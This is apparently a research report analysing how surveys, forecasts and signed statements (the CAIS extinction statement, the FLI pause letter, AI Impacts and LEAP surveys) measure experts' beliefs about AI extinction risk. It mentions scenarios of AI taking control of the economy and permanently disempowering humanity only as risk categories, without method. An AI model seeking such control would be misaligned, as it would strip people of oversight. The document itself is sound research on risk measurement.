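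If rapid progress made a large difference, the result would be reversed. In the paper's example, two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% with rapid progress and 2% and 2.4% without it, and the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. Forecasts of catastrophe may well resemble this example more than the economists' growth forecasts do, since the LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Economists who disagree about the speed of AI could therefore have similar growth forecasts but very different estimates of the danger.

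The scenarios stop at 2030, which is a further problem for the 2050 forecasts. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenario. If an economist expected AI in the moderate scenario to stop improving in 2031, the two would disagree about AI's abilities, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues accept that people may have read the scenarios differently, but think this had a limited effect on the results because the written reasons suggest a broadly shared understanding.

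### War and extinction in the written reasons

No heading in the questionnaire mentions catastrophe, war or extinction. The forecasting questions cover topics such as growth, productivity, jobs, wages, wealth, electricity use and life satisfaction. Participants also judged six policies, including retraining for displaced workers and a basic income, but none would restrict dangerous AI systems.

Economists raised these dangers anyway when they explained their growth forecasts. Extreme outcomes under rapid progress were among the most common themes, and the Forecasting Research Institute says these outcomes included existential risks from AI, the collapse of society and war. One economist feared that AI could advance faster than people's means of controlling it, which could lead to large-scale conflict or the misuse of bioweapons, "potentially destroying most of human civilization and thus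 reducing GDP growth to 0".

These unprompted remarks suggest that some economists take the danger seriously, but they don't show how many do. The theme of extreme outcomes also covers political upheaval and people giving up work, so an economist could have contributed to it without thinking about extinction.

The remark about growth falling to zero also shows that growth forecasts are a poor way to record a disaster. If most of civilisation were destroyed, output would fall by more than half, and growth would be far below zero during the collapse. Afterwards, growth could be zero, or very high if the survivors rebuilt quickly.

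### From a growth forecast to a probability of disaster

A reader might conclude from a forecast of 2.5% growth that economists consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely. To see how far this follows, take an economist whose answers for the years before 2050 match the medians. She expects growth of 2.5% a year, with a 10% chance that it will be below 0.4% and a 10% chance that it will be above 5.0%. The argument then runs as follows:

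1. She gives a 10% chance to growth below 0.4% a year.
2. If AI caused a catastrophe by 2050, growth in those years would be below 0.4%.
3. She included such catastrophes when she chose her numbers.
4. She therefore gives an AI catastrophe by 2050 a probability of at most 10%.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but 10% is a high upper limit. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 5%, and in LEAP's 2026 survey the experts' median was 2%. An economist who agreed with either group could have given the growth forecasts above. The table shows two economists who submit the same three numbers.

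| What happens before 2050 | First economist | Second economist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe, with growth below 0.4% | 0% | 8% |
| Growth below 0.4% for other reasons | 10% | 2% |
| Growth between 0.4% and 2.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Growth between 2.5% and 5.0% | 40% | 40% |
| Growth above 5.0% | 10% | 10% |

The second premise is also doubtful. The growth question for 2050 covers only 2045 to 2049, so years of rapid rebuilding could follow a catastrophe in 2035 before that period begins. If AI systems took control of the economy without killing anyone, growth might be higher than ever. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply to a permanent loss of human control, which many people count as an existential catastrophe.

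As for the third premise, an economist may have left out scenarios in which humanity goes extinct, because a growth forecast for them seems meaningless. Her 2.5% forecast would then apply only if the United States survives, and it would put no limit on the probability of extinction.

The scenarios give a lower ceiling on the risk only if a catastrophe requires AI to surpass humans by 2030. The ceiling would then be 0.14 × 10% = 1.4%, because the rapid scenario has a 14% chance and, assuming rapid progress, the median economist gives a 10% chance to growth below 1.0%. But an economist who expects AI to surpass humans in 2035 would put most of her probability on the slow and moderate scenarios, and most of her risk would be there too.

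Modest growth forecasts probably go with lower estimates of the danger, though one doesn't strictly imply the other. An economist who thinks businesses will take decades to put capable AI to use presumably also expects governments to have more time to notice problems. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought explosive growth much less likely than AI experts did, and they also gave lower probabilities of extinction. Karger and colleagues found that participants with lower growth forecasts were less likely to mention extreme outcomes of rapid progress, but those outcomes include good ones, so this is only weak evidence that they feared AI less.

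One of the policy questions may indicate what economists think of the danger better than their growth forecasts do. Participants judged a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would spend 0.4% of national output each year to speed up AI research and infrastructure. 55.8% of the economists said it should go ahead with at most minor changes. Someone who thought faster AI progress had a sizeable chance of ending humanity would be unlikely to agree, unless they thought it safer for the United States to develop advanced AI first. So most of these economists probably don't see extinction as a likely result of advanced AI, though one who put the risk at 1% could still have supported the project because they expected large benefits.

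### Economist panels and economists' models

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of prominent American economists. According to Karger and colleagues, it asked the panel in 2025 whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. These questions measured agreement with a claim and did not cover human survival, though the Clark Center or another panel may have asked about existential risk at another time.

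Economists have become more worried about AI in the past year, but mainly about jobs. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a *New York Times* article by Ben Casselman, who writes that economists used to be sceptical, almost dismissive, when discussing AI's impact. According to Casselman, most still see little evidence that AI is disrupting the job market, but they have started to take seriously the possibility that it soon could. Economists can become more worried about unemployment without changing their views on the risk of extinction.

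Some economists write about extinction, but in theoretical models, which are easy to mistake for evidence of what the profession believes. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), a review of the field, reports that Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek identified the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI as a gap between economic theory and research on the future. Trammell later co-wrote the 2026 survey.

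Charles Jones of Stanford University has modelled the choice between faster growth and existential risk. In such models, the economist assumes one or more probabilities of extinction and works out whether the benefits of AI would justify the risk.

In a much simpler version, suppose that people's lives are worth 100 units of welfare without advanced AI, 110 with it, and nothing if it kills everyone. If the probability of extinction is *p*, developing AI is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × 110 is more than 100, or when *p* is below about 9%. This threshold depends only on the assumed welfare values, so an economist who believes the real risk is one in a million could publish the same result.

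## Signed statements as evidence of what scientists believe

About 20 physicists and 25 researchers in medicine and the life sciences have signed a statement calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. Some scientists far from computer science are therefore willing to endorse this view publicly, but the signatures aren't evidence of what share of physicists or biologists would agree, or of how likely any of the signers thinks extinction is.

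### What the signers affirm

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, published its "pause letter" on 22 March 2023. Signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI non-profits. Everyone else first saw the letter when asked to sign it, and had to accept or refuse the whole text.

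The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 is the only one of the four main statements that is specifically about extinction. The center wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the most severe risks seriously, so it kept the text to one sentence that people with different views could sign. The signatories included Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of doom at 99.9%, and Bruce Schneier, who did not think AI posed a risk of extinction.

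Two later statements are about policy. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. Its reasons include engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment, so an economist who worries only about unemployment could sign it in good conscience.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely, and strong public support. The statement's introduction mentions possible human extinction, but also economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not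 Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads it as a demand that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of bringing about superintelligence under present conditions. Someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could also sign, since they would expect to lose nothing from the ban.

| Statement | What signers ask for | Can someone sign who thinks extinction very unlikely? |
| --- | --- | --- |
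| Pause letter (March 2023) | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Yes, for example to limit the spread of false information |
| Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Yes, if a small chance is enough to justify the effort |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | Yes, for example because of unemployment |
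| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Yes, for example to protect civil liberties |

### How organisers gathered and checked the names

The pause letter had false signatures from the start. People shared it on social media before the institute was ready to publish, and pranksters added names. Anthony Aguirre of the institute confirmed to Pirate Wires that the signatures of Sam Altman and Bill Gates were fake (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). The institute removed them, but Altman's name came back, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top.

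The Future of Life Institute has since tightened its procedure. Every signer must confirm an email address, filters look for spam and duplicates, and a staff member reviews the entry. The institute labels signers "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared that they signed. These steps are a reasonable check on identity, but they don't show whether a signer read the text carefully.

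It is uncertain how many people signed the pause letter. On 31 March 2023, Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The same day, the Future of Life Institute claimed that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. The institute was probably receiving names faster than it could check and publish them. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students who interviewed early signers, put the total at over 50,000 within two months, but the institute lists 31,810.

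The number of signatures on the superintelligence statement is also unclear. The institute's website showed 134,015 in June 2026, while the statement's own website showed 71,390 in July, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. I found no explanation for the difference. Neither total shows how many scientists signed, because members of the public can sign too.

The Red Lines organisers concentrated on prominent people. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports more than 200 signatories at the launch, including 10 Nobel laureates, and the call's website later claimed over 300. The organisers say in a press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), that support has spread beyond AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. Of these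 three groups, only the economists could count as scientists outside machine learning.

Nobel prizes are a poor way to pick out the signatories who work outside machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize for work on neural networks, so a "Nobel laureate in physics" on a list of signatories may be a machine learning researcher.

### Which outside scientists signed the extinction statement

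The Center for AI Safety's list is the best to classify by discipline because most entries give a job title and an institution. The Center also filtered the names for prominence before publishing them, so the list contains few ordinary members of the public. Its press release lists philosophers, physicists, economists, climate scientists and others among the signatories but doesn't give the number from each field, and I found no published count by discipline.

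An incomplete copy of the list from October 2024 has roughly 690 names. The Center labels about 310 of them "AI Scientists" and nearly all the rest "Other Notable Figures". The table covers the "Other Notable Figures" who hold an academic or research post and whose printed title or institution names a field outside computing. Anyone with several fields counts once, under the first that qualifies. The counts come from reading the list by hand and could be off by one or two.

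| Field | Signers |
| --- | --- |
| Philosophy and ethics | 26 |
| Medicine and life sciences | 25 |
| Physics and astronomy | 20 |
| Psychology and cognitive science | 9 |
| Law | 8 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 7 |
| Economics | 7 |
| Political science | 5 |
| Chemistry, materials and nuclear science | 3 |
| Climate and environment | 3 |
| All ten fields | 113 |

The other 260 or so are executives, officials, computer scientists, artists, people in smaller fields such as history, and professors listed without a field.

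The rule misses some outside scientists. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist, but his entry mentions only Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb appears as a "Professor of Science". Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, is listed among the "AI Scientists", as is a professor of cardiology. So 113 is probably too low, though some people in the table, including several of the philosophers, work mainly on AI.

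The choice of list also affects how many natural scientists appear to have signed. By January 2026 the Center was displaying a shorter list of 50 names, 29 of them "AI Scientists". Only one of the other 21, the climate scientist Alan Robock, holds a post in the natural sciences. The long list includes about 50 people who work in the natural sciences, medicine or environmental studies.

Signers from the same field tend to appear together in the list. Most of the physicists are in one stretch, many of the philosophers in another, and the psychologists in a third. Perhaps the organisers contacted one field at a time, or signers passed the statement to colleagues. Either way, the gap between the 20 signers in physics and astronomy and the 3 in chemistry, materials and nuclear science may be due more to who received an email than to which profession is more worried.

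For the same reason, the physicists' signing rate is unknown. The 20 who signed would be half of those invited if 40 physicists received an invitation, but 1% if 2,000 did.

Some of the outside signers had worked on existential risk long before 2023. The astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price helped found a research centre on the subject at Cambridge. Their signatures are good evidence of their own views, but little evidence of what other astronomers and philosophers believe.

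The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 can't fill the gap, because its signers work at AI companies.

### A signer at 1% and a non-signer at 10%

Suppose an epidemiologist puts the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 1%, and a physicist puts it at 10%. The epidemiologist signs the Center's statement because a 1% chance of eight billion deaths averages out to 80 million deaths, and she thinks a danger of that size deserves as much effort as pandemics. The physicist refuses to sign because he thinks public talk of extinction will make governments race to build the technology first. Anyone who sees only the list of signatories will think the epidemiologist is more worried.

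People have made both of these arguments. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that we should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. Koppel is extremely worried and may well put the risk higher, but 1% would be enough for his argument. An editorial in Nature made an argument like the physicist's, that the image of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations and weakens the case for regulating companies. Someone can accept that argument whatever probability they give to extinction.

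The absence of a signature on the pause letter can be misleading as evidence of whether someone fears extinction from AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is an example, although he isn't an outside scientist. He did not sign the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Two months later he signed the extinction statement, as Fortune (2023) reported. Earlier that year he had described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us".

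A signature can still be evidence of belief if worried scientists are more likely to sign than others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scientists put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and 10% of these 200 sign a statement, along with 2% of the other 800. Then 20 of the 36 signers, or about 56%, put the risk that high, compared with 20% of all 1,000 scientists.

| Estimate of the risk | Scientists | Sign | Don't sign |
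| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% or more | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Below 10% | 800 | 16 | 784 |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 | 964 |

Of the 36 signers, 20 (56%) hold the strong view, compared with 20% of the whole group. A signature should therefore considerably raise our estimate of the probability that a scientist holds this view, although nearly half the signers don't. A missing signature should barely change the estimate, since 19% of non-signers hold the view.

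The odds that a signer holds the view are the odds for the whole group multiplied by the signing rate among people who hold it and divided by the rate among those who don't. Here the group's odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the ratio of signing rates is 10% / 2% = 5, so a signer's odds are 1.25, a probability of 56%. For real statements, nobody knows the signing rates. The same 36 signatures could come from a profession where 600 people hold the strong view and 5% of them sign, along with 1.5% of the other 400. So the count alone can't show whether a fifth of a profession is very worried or most of it is.

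### What signers gave as their reasons

Struckman and Kupiec's study of the pause letter is the only follow-up with signers we found. They interviewed 21 people and also collected written answers. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought a pause was the wrong request. The signers wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act, or get the public to pay attention. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, described weighing up whether to sign: "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

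Most of the named participants work in computing, but a few don't. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry in Vancouver, thought it wise to step back and give everyone "a chance to breathe a bit". He worried that a few companies were becoming more powerful than most countries, and that people would hand over more and more of their thinking to machines. Alejandro Bernardin, who works in computational biology in Chile, talked about who would pay people without jobs. Someone could have these concerns without believing that AI might cause extinction, but a few quotations from a long conversation don't show that Reiner and Bernardin dismissed the possibility.

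Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, studies the danger from superintelligence. He also told students that AI could lead to fusion energy and cures for cancer, so an outsider who took his signature for general hostility to the technology would be wrong.

Several participants later signed the extinction statement too, including Petersen, Rosman and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. In April 2023 Vardi had said "Doomsday is not upon us", adding that he wasn't saying whether it was coming, and that the clear and present danger had to come first. This view is consistent with signing a statement that calls extinction risk a priority without giving a date, but few people who saw his name on the list would have guessed he held it.

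According to *Wired*'s summary of the study, quoted by MIT News, "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". This may not hold for everyone who signed, because the students reached only early signers with public email addresses, plus some from MIT. They asked whether the letter reflected a signer's own thoughts and whether AI was likely to do more good than harm. They didn't ask for the probability of extinction, so we can't tell from their results whether a typical signer would have said 0.1% or 20%.

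### Letters that reject the claim or concern something else

In July 2023 BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published a letter whose signers strongly disagreed with the doomsday predictions of Altman and Elon Musk, according to Fortune (2023). BCS had earlier called the proposed pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. The letter is the clearest signed rejection found for this report, but it came from a computing body, so it is poor evidence of what biologists or physicists believe.

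Reuters reported that four AI experts had expressed concern about the pause letter, which cited their work. They objected to how the letter used their research, and that objection alone doesn't show their estimates of the risk.

A narrow search found no letter in which scientists outside machine learning reject the possibility of extinction from AI. Many may still reject it, because scientists who dismiss the idea have much less reason to organise a letter than those who worry about it.

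Many scientists have signed statements about using AI in their own work. In 2024, researchers who use AI to design proteins published commitments that include buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. These commitments concern misuse by people and don't show whether the signers expect AI to act against humanity.

The Leiden Declaration, which concerns AI in research, had 4,440 signers when its *Signatories* list was copied. Many had a confirmed email address or a researcher's identification number, and several appear to be mathematicians. One signer commented that if experts lack the time or methods to check AI's results, nobody can trust those results. The declaration has more than six times as many names as the Center's published list. This difference doesn't show that scientists care more about checking results than about extinction, because the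 Center filtered its names for prominence and many of the declaration's signers may never have received the Center's statement.

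## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Survey designers choose the wording of the questions and the format of the answers, and those choices can change a risk estimate enormously. In one study, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, then at one in 15 million when asked again in a different format.

AI researchers' answers also shift with the wording, though the shifts found so far are much smaller. None of these studies looked separately at biologists, physicists or economists.

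| What differed between the questions | Who answered | Kind of comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentages, or odds beside examples of rare events | The public only | Same people, asked twice |
| Fixed dates or fixed probabilities | AI researchers | Random assignment |
| Automating all "tasks" or all "occupations" | AI researchers | Random assignment |
| Three versions of the extinction question | AI researchers | Random assignment |
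| Type of harm and period covered | AI experts and superforecasters | Same people, two questions |
| An open question about worries or a prompted probability | AI researchers | Two separate surveys |

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare their answers with those from the XPT, its 2022 forecasting tournament. The graduates' median was 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that he at first wondered whether the team had learned anything by asking the superforecasters and experts.

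The institute then went back to the same group with ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. People quote both of the new medians when they discuss the study, but only the second is specifically about AI.

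The institute changed two things at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered. A full test would need four groups:

| Median for extinction from any cause | No examples | Examples of rare events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | No result |
| Answer as "1 in X" | No result | 1 in 15 million |

Respondents were also answering the question for the second time. Some may have taken being asked again, now with a list of very unlikely events, as a hint that their first answer had been too high.

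The examples probably had a large effect on the answers. The median of 1 in 15 million is suspiciously close to one of them, the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become president. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger can't tell whether these people are poor judges of small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk is very low. If they would have chosen the bottom of any list, their answers mean only "very unlikely".

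The change from percentages to odds may have contributed too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a risk less threatening when it is given as a percentage than as a frequency, such as "1 in 20 people". Someone expressing the same mild worry in both formats would therefore give a lower probability in odds. This effect fits the direction of the result but seems far too weak to explain a 600,000-fold drop. The same article advises against making people compare "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which these respondents had to do.

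Answers given as percentages can also be hard to interpret. Karger thinks people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

By September 2024, when the interview with Karger came out, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. It would probably affect them less, because many experts already have a number in mind and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. But the effect could still be large. Even if it were only a thousandth as large for nuclear specialists, their estimates would drop 600-fold, turning 3% into 1 in 20,000.

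AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that machine learning researchers who answer 5% really mean a tiny probability. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. Many others answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant tiny probabilities. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have had more time to notice such a mistake, yet their answers are similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers.

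The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates' answers did go from 5% to 1 in 15 million, whatever the reason. The last argument is better, although people who think the risk is high also have more reason to think about it. AI Impacts is right that the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate, and it knew of only one observation of the effect.

Researchers can test which question format is more accurate by asking about events with known frequencies. Karger demonstrated this by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, another rare cause of death, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, much closer to the roughly one in 50,000 that Karger remembered from the data. One guess proves little, but an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was running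 the same kind of test on a larger scale. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events.

### Dates, tasks and occupations

The best evidence that wording affects experts comes from questions about when AI will reach a given ability. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly chose half of the respondents to receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone by each date.

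Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a date put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who were given a date and asked for a probability put it 34 years away. A consistent person would express the same beliefs under either wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, found effects of this framing in all its prediction questions and in the pilot studies. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so the survey team averages the two.

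Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made an even larger difference. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. The 69-year gap surprised the survey team because an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks.

The two questions differed by more than one word, however. Only respondents who got the tasks version were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the occupations version first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further away than an abstract phrase like "every task" does.

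The answers to these questions show that framing can affect even people who know a technology well, so it is hard to assume that it wouldn't affect a virologist or an economist. The questions are about dates, though, so they don't measure how much the wording would change the same researchers' risk estimates.

### Three versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts also randomly assigned researchers to three versions of its main question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

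| What the question gives as the cause | Time limit | Median in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Future AI advances" | None | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 5% |

Advances in AI could end humanity through loss of control or in other ways, such as misuse by people. The probability for AI advances in general should therefore be at least as high as the probability for loss of control, but the median was higher for loss of control. The same reversal appeared in the 2022 round, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

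Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause gives people a story to imagine, which makes the outcome seem more probable. The vaguer phrase "future AI advances" leaves them to come up with a story themselves.

The doubling of the median makes the effect of the wording look larger than it was, because researchers tend to answer in round numbers. Across AI Impacts' questions on outcomes as bad as extinction, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The question about control must be at the top of that range, since its median of 10% means at least half of the answers were 10% or more. The wording therefore moved at most about one researcher in seven from below 10% to 10% or more.

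The 100-year limit made no difference to the median. Most researchers may expect any such disaster to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. We can't tell which from the medians.

None of the three versions shows how much of the 5% or 10% is for literal extinction. AI Impacts concedes this, and reports that some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction. It chose the broader phrase to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. A fourth version that mentioned only extinction would have shown how much the broader phrase adds to the estimates.

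### Broader harms over a thousand years

The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues shows how much a disagreement can depend on the outcome and time period specified in the question. Over eight weeks, it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants. The two groups were chosen for their opposing views, so they don't represent any profession.

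| Median probability | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI causes any of a broader set of harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The broader set included extinction, whether AI caused it deliberately, by accident or because people misused it. It also included a 50% fall in population caused by AI with the wrong goals, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

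This comparison also changed two things at once, but a rough calculation shows how much the longer period could explain. A thousand years contains about 13 periods as long as 2023 to 2100 (77 years). If the sceptics thought each period carried the same 0.12% risk of existential catastrophe, their estimate for the thousand years would be 1 − (1 − 0.0012)¹³, or about 1.5%. They gave the broader set of harms 30%, about 20 times as much. The rest must come from the additional harms, from a belief that the danger will grow after 2100, or from both.

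For the concerned group, the same calculation gives 1 − (1 − 0.20)¹³, or about 94%. Their actual answer was 40%, even though the question covered more kinds of harm. They evidently expect most of the danger to come early and think humanity will be much safer if it gets through this century.

The participants' other answers also point to timing. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. In a survey of biologists that covered only the period to 2100, someone with the sceptics' views would appear unworried, even though they might see a 30% chance that AI will eventually do humanity terrible harm.

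### Naming a worry and judging one

University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, who categorized most of the answers by hand, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers (about 126) mentioned existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

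A fairer count would include some neighbouring categories: the alignment or control of AI (4.0% of answers), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), and humans losing their agency or sense of meaning (1.0%). Adding these to the 3.4% gives 10.4%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories (the shares in the full table add up to about 137%).

Even 10.4% is far below the 38% to 51% of researchers who gave extinction-like outcomes at least a 10% chance when AI Impacts asked about those outcomes specifically. The two findings are compatible because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. A question about the greatest worry, like the one in the poll of Nobel laureates, doesn't record the lesser ones.

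The open question did reveal that one respondent had considered the catastrophic scenario and rejected it as a concern, which a probability could not have shown. This respondent, whose answer is listed under malicious use in Karanam's table, was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about how people use much simpler systems. That is better evidence of disbelief than an answer that never mentions extinction. The published figures don't show how many others also considered the scenario and rejected it.

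The gap between the surveys cannot be attributed to prompting alone, because different researchers answered them in different years. Asking a random half of one sample the open question and the other half the prompted one would isolate the effect of prompting. Including scientists from other fields would show whether prompting matters more for people who seldom think about AI.

### Asking what other people will say

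Even a survey's organisers can misreport what a question measured, as happened with one item on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. The item asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for the AI progress that had occurred. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose it, but the institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

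Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 10% = 17%, so her answer is well above her own 10%. A colleague who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance could give the same answer if he expects the panel to be slow to admit it, with only 30% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 4% if it doesn't: 0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 4% = 17%.

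The best answer depends on the scoring rule too. The institute scores this item by squared error, which rewards her for giving the average, 17%. If it used absolute error, she should give the share she thinks most likely, 10%. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to entering their own probability, so the published 23% is probably a mixture of answers to two different questions.

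The institute chose this odd wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It could have kept this advantage by asking experts separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of others' answers, as it had already done in the XPT. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the fifth of XPT experts who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 32%. Asking experts only what they thought others would say could not have revealed this difference.

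The LEAP item was about the speed of progress, not catastrophe, and the institute has not published answers to both wordings from the same people, so the size of the error is unknown.

### From a conditional risk to an overall one

Some questions ask how dangerous AI would be if it reached a certain level, and others ask how likely a disaster is overall. AI Impacts' question about the long-run effects of HLMI is of the first kind, because it takes for granted that HLMI will exist. The two kinds of answer are related as follows:

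P(disaster) = P(HLMI) × P(disaster if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(disaster if no HLMI)

A machine learning researcher whose answers match the 2023 survey's main results would give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and a 5% chance of extremely bad effects if it does. Her probability that HLMI arrives by 2047 and has extremely bad effects is then 0.50 × 5% = 2.5%. She might also give weaker AI a 1% chance of causing an equally bad outcome if HLMI hasn't arrived by then, which would bring her total to 2.5% + 0.50 × 1% = 3%.

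The result also depends on how the date question is worded. If she had answered the version about occupations, her even chance would have come in 2116 instead of 2047, and she would not have reached 2.5% until then. The calculation also assumes that HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If she thought it had an 8% chance of going extremely badly if it arrives by 2047 and a 2% chance if it arrives later, her average would still be 5%, but the risk from HLMI arriving by 2047 would be 4% instead of 2.5%.

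In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, converting the forecasts to conditional risks hardly affects the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, their conditional risks are roughly 0.12% / 0.90 = 0.13% and 20% / 0.88 = 23%, slightly further apart than before.

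Whether a question assumes that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive could matter much more for scientists who doubt that it will. Imagine a computer scientist and a chemist who both think HLMI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and who see no danger from anything weaker. The computer scientist gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving this century, and the chemist gives it 10%. Both would answer 10% if asked about the risk if HLMI arrives. If they were asked about the risk from AI this century, the computer scientist would answer 9% and the chemist 1%, and a reader might conclude that chemists think advanced AI is safe.

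## Who is asked, who answers and who stays

A survey's results include a scientist's view only if the organisers have her on their list or reach her with an advertisement (the sampling frame), the invitation appeals to her, she starts answering, and she finishes. If worried scientists get through any of these stages more often than unworried ones, the results will overstate how worried the profession is, and a larger sample won't correct this.

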